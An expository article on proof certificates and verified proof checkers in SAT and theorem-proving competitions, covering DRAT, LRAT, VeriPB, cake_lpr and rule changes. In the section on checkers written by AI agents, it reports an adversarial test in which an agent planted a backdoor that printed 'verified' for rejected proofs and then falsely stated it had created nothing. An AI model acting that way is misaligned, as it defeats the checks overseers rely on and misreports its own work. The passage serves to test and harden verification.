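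*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) gives a version of the eight-clause proof with an extra clause, (1 3), between (1 2) and (1). It deletes C5 before adding (1), so the check of (1) has to use (1 3). Without that deletion, a backward checker could confirm (1) by the route in the table, which doesn't need (1 3). It would then never mark or test (1 3), and could write out a trimmed proof without it. But the checker might instead use (1 3) to derive that variable 3 is true, and then the clause would stay. To keep the set of marked clauses small, DRAT-trim propagates with already marked clauses before trying the others. The marked clauses of the original formula form an unsatisfiable core, which can show an engineer which requirements contradict each other. In this example, the core is all eight clauses.

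Backward checking also has disadvantages. It can't begin until the solver has finished, and it is hard to spread over several processors because the checker identifies which clauses matter only as it goes. It also makes the checker more complicated, and so harder to trust.

DRAT as checked differs from DRAT as defined because of how checkers speed up propagation. Searching the whole formula for unit clauses after every new value would be slow, so a checker, like a solver, "watches" two literals in each clause and looks at the clause again only when one of them becomes false. If the proof deletes a clause that had forced a value, other values may have depended on that one, and some of them may still follow from other clauses. The checker would then have to work out again which values to keep. DRAT-trim avoids this by ignoring deletions of unit clauses, as Heule documents.

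An extra clause in the formula makes the RUP test easier to pass, because propagation can use it. It can make the RAT test harder, because the clause may contain the opposite of the pivot, and then one more resolvent has to pass. DRAT-trim can therefore accept proofs that are wrong under the written definition and reject proofs that are right. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, point out that the method is still sound, since any formula whose proof passes under the altered rules is unsatisfiable. They wrote a checker that follows the written definition, with negligible extra running time, and found that the two versions of DRAT disagreed fairly often on proofs from real solvers. Under the 2026 rules, such a disagreement could disqualify a solver whose proofs are correct under the written definition.

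### LRAT hints

Most of the work in checking a DRAT proof is finding the unit clauses. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that a single new clause may take thousands of propagation steps. Their format, LRAT, numbers every clause and gives each new clause hints that list, in order, the clauses that become unit and then the one in conflict. For (1 2) in the example, the hints are 1, 5 and 3, the clauses in the first row of the table. The checker looks up C1, confirms that all its literals but one are false, sets the remaining one to true, and does the same with C5. It then confirms that every literal in C3 is false. The step fails if any hint is wrong.

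A RAT step needs a list of hints for each resolvent. This is the LRAT line that adds (1) as the first clause of the proof:

`9 1 0 -2 5 8 -6 1 8 -7 5 1 0`

The 9 is the number of the new clause. Its literals come next, here only 1, followed by a zero. The -2 introduces the resolvent with C2, and the 5 and 8 after it mean that C5 becomes unit and C8 is then in conflict. The groups that start with -6 and -7 do the same for C6 and C7. The checker sets variable 1 to false before it starts on the hints, so it does not need C2, C6 or C7 for that step. It must check that the line covers every clause containing -1, because otherwise a proof could leave out a resolvent that fails the check and add a clause that excludes all solutions.

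The files are larger, but Iser and Schreiber report that checking is often at least ten times faster. One program can write the proof and another can add the hints. In 2016, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that having solvers produce LRAT directly would slow them down and require complicated code, so they extended DRAT-trim to write an LRAT proof after checking a DRAT one. A second, much simpler program then checks the LRAT proof against the original formula. If the second program is correct, a mistake in DRAT-trim cannot lead to a false result. This matters in practice because Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports a soundness defect in DRAT-trim. The second program does no searching, so it is small enough for people to prove it correct.

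### Proofs with inequalities

VeriPB, a newer format with its own checker, replaces clauses with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. The clause (1 -2 3) becomes x<sub>1</sub> + (1 − x<sub>2</sub>) + x<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1. RUP works for inequalities too, and Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* that simple rewriting turns a DRAT proof into a VeriPB proof. They see no reason for a solver to switch if DRAT already captures its reasoning efficiently. VeriPB's benefit is arithmetic, because a proof may add inequalities together, or divide one by a whole number and round. Suppose there are three pigeons and two holes, and let p, q and r be 1 if the first, second or third pigeon is in the first hole. The clauses that forbid sharing become p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Their sum is 2p + 2q + 2r ≤ 3, and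 halving and rounding down gives p + q + r ≤ 1, so the hole has at most one pigeon. The same is true of the other hole, so the two holes have at most two pigeons in total. But each of the three pigeons needs a hole, so the total must be at least three, and adding up the inequalities gives the contradiction.

Symmetry breaking is easier to justify in VeriPB because a single inequality can order assignments. The values of x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> can be read as a binary number. If y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub> are the values after applying a symmetry, the solver adds the inequality 2<sup>n−1</sup>x<sub>1</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub> ≤ 2<sup>n−1</sup>y<sub>1</sub> + … + y<sub>n</sub>, which keeps only assignments whose number the symmetry does not make smaller. If a solution violates this, applying the symmetry gives another solution with a smaller number. That solution may violate the inequality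 for a different symmetry, but applying that symmetry makes the number smaller again, and this can't go on forever. So if there are any solutions, at least one satisfies all the inequalities. Bogaerts and colleagues built this argument into VeriPB as its "dominance" rule, under which the checker only has to confirm, for each symmetry separately, that one application makes the number smaller. A RAT step is harder to justify because the changed assignment must satisfy every clause already in the formula, including those that broke earlier symmetries. The coefficients in the inequality double with each variable and become unwieldy for large symmetries, so Anders and colleagues later found a way to express the order with extra variables instead. The VeriPB project now lists BreakID, the symmetry breaker used in the 2013 winner, among the programs that can write its proofs.

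## Who checks the proof checker?

An accepted proof is only as reliable as the program that accepted it. When proofs became compulsory, the SAT Competition relied on DRAT-trim and its forerunner, fast C programs that nobody had proved correct. A bug in such a checker can let a false "unsatisfiable" result through, just as a solver bug could before proofs were required. Heule, who helped write both checkers, acknowledged the problem in a paper with Hunt and colleagues. *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs* warns that proof checkers "are not trivial and can have bugs as well".

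A second ordinary program that checked the proof checker would itself need checking, so researchers wrote checkers and proved, in a proof assistant, that the checkers never accept a refutation of a satisfiable formula. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, including proofs about other programs. People still have to trust the proof assistant, but no longer have to trust the checker's code line by line.

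### Splitting the work between two programs

The first verified checker for proofs with RAT steps was too slow to use. Wetzler and colleagues had written it in ACL2, a theorem prover and Lisp-based programming language. The checker took about a week to verify a proof that DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds. It kept its data in lists, where finding an entry means stepping through the ones before it, and it couldn't delete clauses. It also had to search for unit clauses without the low-level shortcuts that make DRAT-trim fast but make a program harder to prove correct.

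With LRAT, a verified checker could leave the searching to DRAT-trim. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers, one in ACL2 and one in the proof assistant Coq. They note that DRAT-trim might turn an incorrect proof into a correct one. This is harmless because the verified checker checks the new proof against the original formula, and any valid refutation shows that the formula is unsatisfiable.

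The new ACL2 checker took less than three seconds to check the proof that had taken a week. Its developers reached this speed through a series of versions, each of which they proved correct. An early version spent 69% of its time looking up clauses, partly because deleted clauses left entries behind. Clearing these out, storing variable values in an array and reading the proof file in sections cut the time for one 5.6-gigabyte proof from 89 minutes to just over four. DRAT-trim took 20 minutes to prepare the hints for that proof, so the verified check added less than a quarter to that time.

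The developers expected the competition to use their checker in 2017. Heule and colleagues describe the chain of programs used in 2018:

1. The solver writes a DRAT proof.
2. DRAT-trim checks the proof, shortens it and writes an LRAT file.
3. The verified program, ACL2check, checks the LRAT file against the original formula.

The organisers counted a formula as refuted only if ACL2check accepted the result. A solver could still lose credit for a correct refutation because of a bug in DRAT-trim, for instance if DRAT-trim wrote a wrong hint.

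### What the theorems cover

The correctness theorems for these checkers all establish that if the checker accepts a proof file for a formula, the formula is unsatisfiable. This holds for every formula and every proof file, including files full of nonsense, so nobody has to trust the solver or the program that adds the hints. The theorems differ in how much of the running program they cover.

The theorem for ACL2check is about the checker's source code. An ordinary Lisp compiler turns this code into machine code, so a compiler bug could still lead to a wrong verdict.

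GRAT, by Peter Lammich, also has two parts. An unverified program, gratgen, reads the DRAT proof and adds hints, and a verified one, gratchk, checks the result. Lammich explains in *GRAT* that he verified gratchk in Isabelle/HOL, and that the verification covers Standard ML functions, starting once the formula is an array of integers in memory. The code that reads the formula from a file and prints the verdict is unverified. Lammich also proved that two definitions of "unsatisfiable" are equivalent. One of them uses little more than basic list operations, so that readers can easily see that it means what it should.

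The correctness theorem for cake_lpr covers its machine code. In *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, Tan, Heule and Myreen wrote the checker in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. Using the proof assistant HOL4, they proved that if the compiled program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the file named on the command line contains an unsatisfiable formula. The program may run out of memory, in which case it doesn't print that line. A solver that writes LRAT itself can skip DRAT-trim and send its proof straight to cake_lpr. The competition used this checker in 2020.

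CakePB is a verified checker that works with VeriPB, the checker for proofs with inequalities. VeriPB rewrites a proof into a more explicit form, which CakePB then checks. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem almost identical to the one for cake_lpr, except that it also covers the translation of clauses into inequalities. CakePB and cake_lpr share their definitions of the file format and of satisfiability. Anyone who has reviewed these definitions for one checker need not review them again for the other, but a mistake in them would affect both.

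| Verified checker | Unverified program that runs first | Proof assistant | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2check | DRAT-trim | ACL2 | Lisp source code |
| gratchk | gratgen | Isabelle/HOL | Standard ML source code, starting from an array of integers |
| cake_lpr | DRAT-trim or DPR-trim | HOL4 | x64 machine code, including reading the formula and printing the verdict |
| CakePB | VeriPB | HOL4 | x64 machine code, including reading the formula and printing the verdict |

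Lammich has since extended verification below source code as well. *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a newer LRAT checker that is proved correct down to its LLVM code, an intermediate stage between source code and machine code. It can check a proof while the solver is still writing it.

### A choice of checkers since 2023

Until 2022 the SAT Competition's organisers required all entrants to use the DRAT proof format. That December, the competition's *Call for Verified Proof Checkers* (2022) invited anyone to propose a proof format and a working checker for it. The checker had to be formally verified, but programs that only prepare proofs for it, such as DRAT-trim, could remain unverified. Developers also had to document what they had proved about the checker and measure its speed.

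Checking also had to take only polynomial time in the size of the formula and the proof. Otherwise, a solver could output an empty file and leave the checker to solve the formula.

The new arrangement began with the 2023 competition. Entrants could choose among four checkers, according to *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023). The organisers' presentation, *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023), lists only three: cake_lpr, GRAT, and VeriPB with CakePB. The counts probably differ because cake_lpr can run after either DRAT-trim or DPR-trim. DPR-trim handles DPR, an extension of DRAT whose proof steps can change several variables of an assignment at once.

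In the first year, the organisers noted that the new checkers were "not mature yet" and that their rules did not cover every case. If a checker rejected the proof of a correct "unsatisfiable" answer, the fault could lie in the proof or in the checker. In 2023 the organisers treated the formula as unsolved, and they announced that from 2024 such a proof would disqualify the solver. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that no wrong certificate turned up that year. The organisers also used GRAT, a verified program, in 2024 to check satisfying assignments, which is the easier task.

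The 2026 rules still offer DPR, GRAT and VeriPB. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* page also links to a description of a verified checker for "substitution redundancy", which allows more general proof steps than DPR.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Writing a verified checker used to take specialists a lot of work. In November 2026, Philipp reported that AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, had written several. The agents produced all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. The checkers cover SAT, SMT and answer-set programming, in which a program's solutions are sets of facts that follow from its rules.

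For each certificate format, agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle that defines what the checker's verdict means. They also wrote a slow reference checker and proved it sound. After Philipp had reviewed the specification and other agents had searched it for counterexamples, it was frozen so that the agents writing the rest could not weaken it to make their task easier. Separate agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust. They used Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, to verify this checker against a copy of the specification adapted to that tool.

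This reduced how much a human had to read. The agents wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust and 45,000 lines of Isabelle, while the specifications take up about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and about as many in the copies for Verus. The Isabelle specification for the LRAT checker is 26 lines long.

But Verus relies on a solver too. It translates each claim about a program into formulas and trusts the SMT solver z3 when it answers "unsatisfiable". So Philipp had the agents extend z3 to write certificates, and the new checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. This would be circular if there were only Rust checkers, but the proofs for the Isabelle versions don't depend on Verus or z3.

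The fast LRAT checker was about eight times faster than cake_lpr on 29 proofs of up to 150 megabytes. Its guarantee is weaker because it relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. In separate testing, it gave the same result as the Isabelle version on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that both had to reject.

One of Philipp's tests made small changes to verified code to see whether Verus would still accept it. In the LRAT checker, the main function decided whether a proof was valid, and the program then called one of two exit functions, which printed the verdict and stopped. The theorem covered the decision but not which exit function the program called. Verus therefore accepted a version with the two calls swapped, which printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

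Philipp closed the gap by adding a precondition to the accepting exit function. Verus now rejects any version of the program that calls this function without proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof still doesn't cover the few lines inside the exit functions, and an AI agent told to attack the system exploited this. It changed those lines so that the program printed "s VERIFIED" for a rejected proof when an environment variable was set, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp responded by freezing the files that contain this code.

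The theorem for cake_lpr rules out the swapped calls because it covers the text the program prints. The theorem for gratchk doesn't rule them out, because gratchk's printing code is unverified.

### The defect in DRAT-trim

Philipp's agents also tested existing tools against the new checkers and other independent programs. They found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

A bug in DRAT-trim makes it read numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads 010 as eight. The formula with the two clauses "8" and "-010" is satisfiable, because the first clause makes variable 8 true and the second makes variable 10 false. But DRAT-trim reads the second clause as "-8", finds a contradiction and accepts a proof that consists of only the empty clause.

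This defect is unlikely to have changed a competition result. Programs that write formulas and proofs don't normally put zeros in front of numbers. A solver would also have had to report "unsatisfiable" falsely, and one that read the file correctly would have found the satisfying assignment. Since the organisers added a verified checker, a false proof must get past that as well. From 2014 until 2017 or 2018, they relied on DRAT-trim alone and had no such protection. Philipp tested one version of DRAT-trim and reports no affected result, but this doesn't rule one out.

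The other two defective checkers read LRAT. One, lrat-check, comes with DRAT-trim. It accepted an empty clause with no hints, so it would accept a refutation of any formula. Someone had already reported this bug. The other, lrat-trim, could accept a false proof when a clause contained both a variable and its negation. The verified checkers rejected all of these false proofs.

Four of the five solvers gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers:

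- z3 did so for a formula about finite sets, with its default settings.
- clasp, a solver for answer-set programs, did so for a program with two solutions. In another case it reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed.
- Boolector and Bitwuzla misread a certain kind of local definition.

The fifth, Sundance, wrote a valid proof for the wrong problem. Scripts for SMT solvers can add a condition and later withdraw it. In Philipp's example, the script states that x is 1, withdraws this, and then states that x is 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because the clauses it received did contradict each other.

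Philipp reported the defects in DRAT-trim, lrat-trim, z3, clasp and Sundance to their maintainers on 18 November 2026. Three days later the clasp developers had fixed both of their bugs, while the DRAT-trim report was still unanswered.

### What an accepted proof still depends on

Verified checkers shrink the trusted base, but several parts of it remain:

- **The specification.** If the definition of "unsatisfiable" is wrong, the theorem is about something else. No tool can confirm that a definition matches what people mean, so people have to read it.
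- **The parser.** The code that reads the formula is unverified in GRAT. For cake_lpr, Tan and colleagues proved that the parser correctly recovers any formula written by their own printing function. This doesn't settle how it should read an unusual file, such as one with "-010" in it.
- **The compiler.** ACL2check, gratchk and Philipp's checkers rely on ordinary compilers. For cake_lpr and CakePB, the compiler is verified.
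- **The proof assistant.** A bug in Isabelle, HOL4 or ACL2 could let a false theorem through. Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that make it possible to prove false claims, which is one reason for keeping the Isabelle versions.
- **The hardware and operating system.** Even the theorem for cake_lpr assumes that the processor and the file system behave as its mathematical model describes.

The soundness theorems also rule out only false acceptance. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy them, and Philipp points out that one with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid proofs would too. In most uses, wrongly rejecting a proof only wastes time, but in the SAT Competition it can now get a solver disqualified. Entrants therefore depend on the checker to accept valid proofs, which the theorems do not guarantee.

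### Verifying the solver instead

A solver that had been proved correct would not need to write certificates. According to Heule and colleagues, Filip Marić verified a conflict-driven clause learning solver in Isabelle in 2010, and other groups followed in 2012 and 2016. But the verified solvers tended to be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones.

Competition results give an idea of how far verified solvers trail the best unverified ones. IsaSAT, a solver verified in Isabelle, entered the Main track in 2023 and 2024. Balyo and colleagues list it second to last overall in 2023, and Heule and colleagues list it last of 14 solvers in 2024, both overall and on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. The 2024 winner, kissat-sc2024, solved 306 of the 400 problems. It had no correctness proof, but it wrote certificates, so a verified checker could confirm each refutation individually,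 and its developers could add techniques without proving anything about the solver's code.

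## What do compulsory proofs cost, and which solvers do they shut out?

Compulsory proofs take up disk space and computing time, and they can cause a solver to lose credit for a correct answer. Some proofs in 2014 exceeded 100 gigabytes. These were extreme cases, but they led the organisers to add a binary format that stores each number in as few bytes as possible. Seven bits of each byte hold part of the number, and the eighth marks whether another byte follows.

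Most proofs are far smaller than that. For *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) ran CaDiCaL on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds. The median LRAT proof was half a gigabyte and the largest was about 14 gigabytes. Checking never took more than a few minutes.

The SAT Competition's time limits allow for much slower checking. Checkers had 20,000 seconds per proof in 2018 and 45,000 seconds, or twelve and a half hours, by 2025, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. They estimate that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. For 2026, the PB Competition planned to allow one hour for solving, five hours for checking and at most 100 gigabytes per proof.

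Some proofs still run out of time. In 2024, when the checkers found no wrong certificate, Heule and colleagues counted 44 timeouts:

- 2 for GRAT, both on the same formula
- 17 for DPR-trim, on ten formulas
- 25 for VeriPB, on 25 formulas

The 2024 counts don't include how many solvers used each checker, so nobody can tell from them which checker is slowest. If a checker times out, the formula counts as unsolved even if the solver's refutation is correct. The 2024 entrants lost credit for 44 refutations because of the proof requirement, most of them probably correct, and the checkers exposed no false ones. The requirement may still have prevented some false refutations, because developers can run the checkers themselves and fix bugs before the deadline.

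A shorter proof doesn't improve a solver's score, as long as the checker finishes in time. Codel and colleagues asked whether a new track should add the checker's time to the solver's. At a seminar in June 2025, Dirk Beyer suggested a track for small proofs. Heule liked the idea but thought the incentives would be tricky to get right (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, 2025). The 2026 competition had neither track.

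### Reasoning that is hard to write as clauses

Some techniques are fast in a solver but awkward to justify in a clausal proof. One is Gaussian elimination on XOR constraints, which state that an odd (or even) number of certain variables are true. Suppose exactly one of a and b is true, exactly one of b and c, and exactly one of a and c. A solver can derive a contradiction with two additions. The sum of the three constraints counts every variable twice, so it must be even, but three odd numbers have an odd sum.

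Clauses are a poor notation for reasoning about XOR constraints. An XOR constraint on k variables excludes half of the 2<sup>k</sup> assignments, and a clause on all k variables excludes only one, so the constraint needs 2<sup>k−1</sup> clauses, or 512 for ten variables. Adding two ten-variable constraints that share a single variable gives one on 18 variables, which needs 131,072 clauses. A DRAT proof can avoid this growth by using new variables to split long constraints into short ones, but then the solver has to write each addition as a series of clauses.

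Paul Beame and Glenn Sun instead extended the proof format. They describe their solver, Xorcle, in *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026). Xorcle learns constraints made of parity equations and logs them in a matching format, LRUP(⊕). It beat Kissat, one of the strongest general solvers, on selected problems stated in terms of such equations. The SAT Competition doesn't offer a checker for this format.

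While DRAT was the only accepted proof format, a solver that relied on general symmetry breaking could not get credit for its refutations in the Main track. Mixed-integer programming solvers, which optimise under linear inequalities, break symmetries by default. Anders and colleagues suggest that the main reason SAT solvers don't is the field's emphasis on proofs.

The proof rule is probably only part of the explanation, since symmetry breaking has drawbacks even when no proof is required. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) point out in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* that the usual symmetry-breaking clauses can greatly enlarge a formula and slow the solver down, especially when the formula is satisfiable.

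### The return of symmetry breaking

VeriPB allowed symmetry breaking back into the competition. In 2023, the first year that organisers accepted its proofs, an implementation in BreakID won a special prize. A year later, BreakID-Kissat came second on satisfiable formulas, solving 152 to the winner's 153, but it apparently came only twelfth of 14 solvers on unsatisfiable ones.

The checker may explain part of that gap. Several of VeriPB's developers also co-wrote BreakID-Kissat. The 25 VeriPB timeouts fell on 25 different formulas, which is consistent with a single solver having caused them all. The organisers don't name the solvers involved, so this is a guess.

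Anders and colleagues measured the overhead of such proofs on 982 formulas from the 2020 to 2024 competitions. The symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma had found at least one symmetry in each formula. They checked only the part of the proof that justifies the added clauses, with a VeriPB time limit of 10,000 seconds per formula.

| | Proofs written | Checked by VeriPB | Also checked by CakePB |
|---|---|---|---|
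| Order as one inequality with huge coefficients | 930 | 806 | 732 |
| Order with extra variables | 982 | 893 | 799 |

The newer method was often many orders of magnitude faster, but VeriPB still failed to verify 89 of its proofs within the limits, and this was before any solver had started on the formula.

Orbitopal fixing avoids the order altogether. In the pigeon problem with four holes, the holes are interchangeable, so any solution could be turned into one with pigeon 1 in hole 4 by swapping hole 4 with the hole that pigeon is in. If pigeon 2 is then in hole 1 or 2, swapping that hole with hole 3 leaves pigeon 1 in place, so pigeon 2 can be limited to holes 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, pigeon 3 can be kept out of hole 1. Satsuma adds these facts as seven clauses of one literal each, such as "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1". For each clause, the proof only has to specify which holes to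 swap. This uses substitution redundancy, a generalisation of RAT in which a step may exchange variables as well as set them.

The method works only on formulas with this kind of structure, and on unsatisfiable formulas it excludes fewer cases than the usual clauses. But one-literal clauses simplify a formula, and the proofs are short and quick to check. In *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026), the same team also allowed clauses of two literals and repeated the process, because simplifying a formula can reveal new symmetries. Running this version first improved CaDiCaL's PAR-2 score on the 2025 competition formulas by 22%.

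An earlier combination of Satsuma and Kissat entered the Main track in 2025 and apparently came 18th of 22 by formulas solved. In 2026, satsuma-iter+kissat won the track. A solver with symmetry breaking was first again, thirteen years after BreakIDGlucose's medal, and the rules now required a proof for every refutation.

The proof requirement thus held back symmetry breaking for years and then influenced the form in which it returned. Anders, Codel and Heule made short certificates one of their three design principles. The requirement only partly explains the result, though, because they adapted orbitopal fixing from mixed-integer programming, where solvers rarely write proofs.

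### Tracks that ask for no proof

The SAT Competition long had a No-Limits track for solvers that could not write proofs. In 2018 the track also admitted portfolios, which combine solvers by different groups, and solvers with secret source code. The organisers, Heule and colleagues, ran the 34 entrants on the same 400 formulas as the Main track and judged them only on their yes-or-no answers. They gave no awards because the best of these solvers did worse than the best in the Main track.

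This suggests that the proof requirement kept few outstanding solvers out of the Main track that year. But it is weak evidence about what unrestricted solvers could have achieved, because the strongest teams had good reason to focus on the more prestigious Main track. By 2024 some No-Limits entrants were publishing their code and writing correct proofs anyway, and the organisers asked why they had entered that track.

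The 2026 competition has an Experimental track for techniques that "are not yet supported by certificate generation". Under the SAT Competition's rules, this track gives awards only to solvers that do better than "any of the top three" in the Main track. The wording leaves it unclear whether beating the third-placed solver is enough. Either way, a developer can't win by avoiding proofs to face weaker opponents. But the comparison relies on unchecked answers, so a bug like the one in BreakIDGlucose could help a solver qualify for an award.

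Researchers disagree about how acceptable such solvers are. At the 2025 seminar, Ciaran McCreesh, who works on proofs for graph problems, said it should not be "socially acceptable" to claim a faster solver without proof logging. Most participants thought banning every algorithm that doesn't certify its results would go too far.

### Proofs from many processors at once

The 2026 Parallel track requires a satisfying assignment for a "satisfiable" result but no proof for an "unsatisfiable" one. The only solver to qualify for the Cloud track, a version of Mallob built purely for speed, didn't write proofs either. The main difficulty is that the best parallel solvers run many search threads on the same formula and let them exchange learned clauses. A thread may derive a clause from one it received from another thread, so its own list of clauses isn't a complete proof.

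In 2023 Dawn Michaelson and colleagues found a workable way to combine the threads' lists of proof steps. Each thread numbers its clauses so that no two clauses in any of the lists share a number. When one thread derives the empty clause, the program traces back through all the lists to collect the steps that clause depends on, and writes them to one file. The file can be hundreds of gigabytes, and a single processor has to check it.

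ImpCheck, by Dominik Schreiber, checks a solver's steps while the solver is running. Each solver thread has its own checker process, which returns a fingerprint for each clause it confirms. Only the checkers can compute these fingerprints. When a thread passes a clause to another, it sends the fingerprint too, and the receiving thread's checker accepts the clause only if the fingerprint matches it. The run leaves no record that an outsider could check afterwards.

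PalRUP, by Götz and colleagues, keeps a separate proof file for each thread. Its checkers also run in parallel, in three stages:

1. Each checker reads one file and tests every clause that the thread derived. It assumes for now that the imported clauses are correct.
2. It sends each imported clause to the checker for the thread that first derived it. The clause's number identifies that thread.
3. Each checker confirms that its own file really contains the clauses that others imported from it.

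Two threads could otherwise justify their clauses by each other, so a clause may depend only on clauses with lower numbers.

| Method | What remains | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | One proof | About the solving time to assemble it and twice that to check it, on 1,520 cores |
| ImpCheck | Nothing | About 21% |
| PalRUP | One file per thread | 13–24% while solving; checking then adds 11% on 48 cores and 48% on 3,072, for runs longer than a minute |

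PalRUP's files are very large because they include every step taken by every thread. On 3,072 cores, the largest proof was about 2 terabytes, for a formula with only 273 variables. Solving took 258 seconds and checking took 127. A machine in the Parallel track is much smaller. At the rate Götz and colleagues measured, 32 threads would write about 50 gigabytes in the 1,000 seconds allowed, which is manageable.

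ImpCheck now has a formally verified counterpart, ImpCake, which takes less than 20% longer to run, according to SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026). PalRUP's checkers are still unverified.

Giving up techniques may reduce a solver's performance more than the checking does. Both ImpCheck and PalRUP accept only clauses that follow logically from earlier ones, which rules out symmetry breaking. In 2024 a version of Mallob with ImpCheck came third in the Parallel track, solving 345 formulas to the winner's 353. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions prepared for that year. "Quick" simplifies formulas with Gaussian elimination and symmetry breaking and searches mainly with Kissat. "Safe" checks every refutation as it runs and has to search with CaDiCaL, which can write the necessary proofs. Quick won the Parallel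 track with 300 formulas, 18 more than the runner-up, while Safe was "significantly weaker overall", according to SAtRes.

### StarExec and what replaced it

Checking thousands of proofs requires a lot of hardware. For years the SAT Competition did not need its own because it ran on StarExec, a computing cluster that Aaron Stump, Geoff Sutcliffe and Cesare Tinelli set up for everyone who works on logic solvers. In 2014 the cluster had 380 processors and 23 terabytes of disk space (Stump, Sutcliffe and Tinelli, *StarExec*, 2014). Organisers could run competitions and store their problem collections there, and researchers without their own cluster could compare solvers under the same conditions.

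The US National Science Foundation funded StarExec with grants of $2.11 million and $1.00 million, according to StarExec's credits. Heule and colleagues report that 16 research communities used it, and that it hosted more than 60 competitions and handled at least half a million solver runs a week. The 2024 SAT Competition was the last one held there.

In 2025 the Main track moved to Beyer's cluster at LMU Munich, where developers had 30 gigabytes of memory instead of the 128 they were used to on StarExec. Several runs crashed after allocating about 20 gigabytes, some because the formula was huge and others because the proof was too big for the checker. Codel and colleagues asked whether to limit the size of the problems or find more memory. The 2026 Main track ran on a cluster in Karlsruhe with a memory limit of 32 gigabytes.

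## Why do theorem-proving competitions stop short of checking every proof step?

CASC, the yearly contest for first-order and higher-order theorem provers, still runs on a StarExec cluster at the University of Miami. It started in 1996 and takes its problems from a public library called TPTP ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"). According to Sutcliffe, its organiser, it had four divisions in July 2026: higher-order theorems, first-order theorems, first-order non-theorems, and theorems stated purely as equations. For a non-theorem, a prover typically has to describe a structure in which the axioms hold and the conjecture fails.

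A problem now counts as solved only if the prover produces an acceptable proof or model. But the organisers mostly check the form of a proof, and the rules don't require anyone to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it.

### From "assurance" to proof

The 2011 rules, in CASC's *Design and Organization*, ranked the provers in each division in one of two ways. In an "assurance" class, a prover only had to report that it had solved the problem. In a "proof" or "model" class, it also had to print an acceptable solution. A prover that couldn't print proofs could still enter the first-order division, and the organisers published the number of problems it solved, but it could not win the trophy.

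| Division | 2011 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | Proof | Proof | Proof |
| First-order non-theorems | Model | Model | Model |
| Higher-order theorems | Assurance | Assurance | Proof |
| Equations only | Assurance | Not held | Proof |
| Theorems with arithmetic | Assurance | Assurance | Not held |
| Large theories, in batches | Assurance | Proof | Not held |

The 2013 edition of CASC's *Design and Organization* states that three divisions "no longer have an assurance ranking class". Two of them, the first-order divisions, had already lost that class in 2011, so it had presumably returned in 2012.

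The requirement decided a division in 2024. Sutcliffe (2025), in *The 12th IJCAR Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*, reports that Vampire, the strongest prover of recent years, solved the most problems among the typed first-order non-theorems but printed no acceptable model. The year before, the panel had refused to count 18 of Vampire's saturations. A saturation is the set of clauses that remains when a prover has drawn every conclusion it needs to consider without reaching a contradiction, and it can serve as evidence that the conjecture doesn't follow. Vampire had simplified all the clauses away before it started, so these saturations were empty and left nothing to inspect.

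The developers admitted that they "failed to finish our satisfiability-certificates homework" in time for 2024. The prover cvc5 also printed some empty models, and the organisers didn't count its models either. iProver won the division, even though 18 of its models didn't count because they were for altered versions of the problems. Many of the uncounted answers were probably right. Sutcliffe thinks the developers lacked time rather than motivation, since a prover already has the information needed for a model when it reaches its answer. In 2025 Vampire won this division too, according to CASC.

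### Testing provers on false theorems

Proofs serve a slightly different purpose at CASC than at the SAT Competition. A SAT solver must determine whether a formula is satisfiable, but every problem in CASC's first-order theorem division is a theorem. A program could therefore answer every problem in that division correctly by printing "Theorem" without attempting a proof.

Before the event, the organisers test the provers for soundness. They give non-theorems to the provers entered for theorems, and theorems to those entered for non-theorems. According to the 2013 CASC rules, this excludes any system "simply delaying for some amount of time" before claiming a solution. The test also catches unintentional bugs. A prover that fails must be repaired by a set deadline or withdrawn.

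After the event, the organisers run the provers on the whole TPTP library. If a prover is found to be unsound before the official report is published, it is disqualified unless someone can show that the fault did not affect the competition. The burden of proof is therefore on the entrant, whereas the SAT Competition's 2013 rules put it on everyone else, which let BreakIDGlucose keep its medal despite its parsing bug. Under CASC's rule, it would have lost its place if the bug had been found before the report was published. The rule has no penalty for faults found later.

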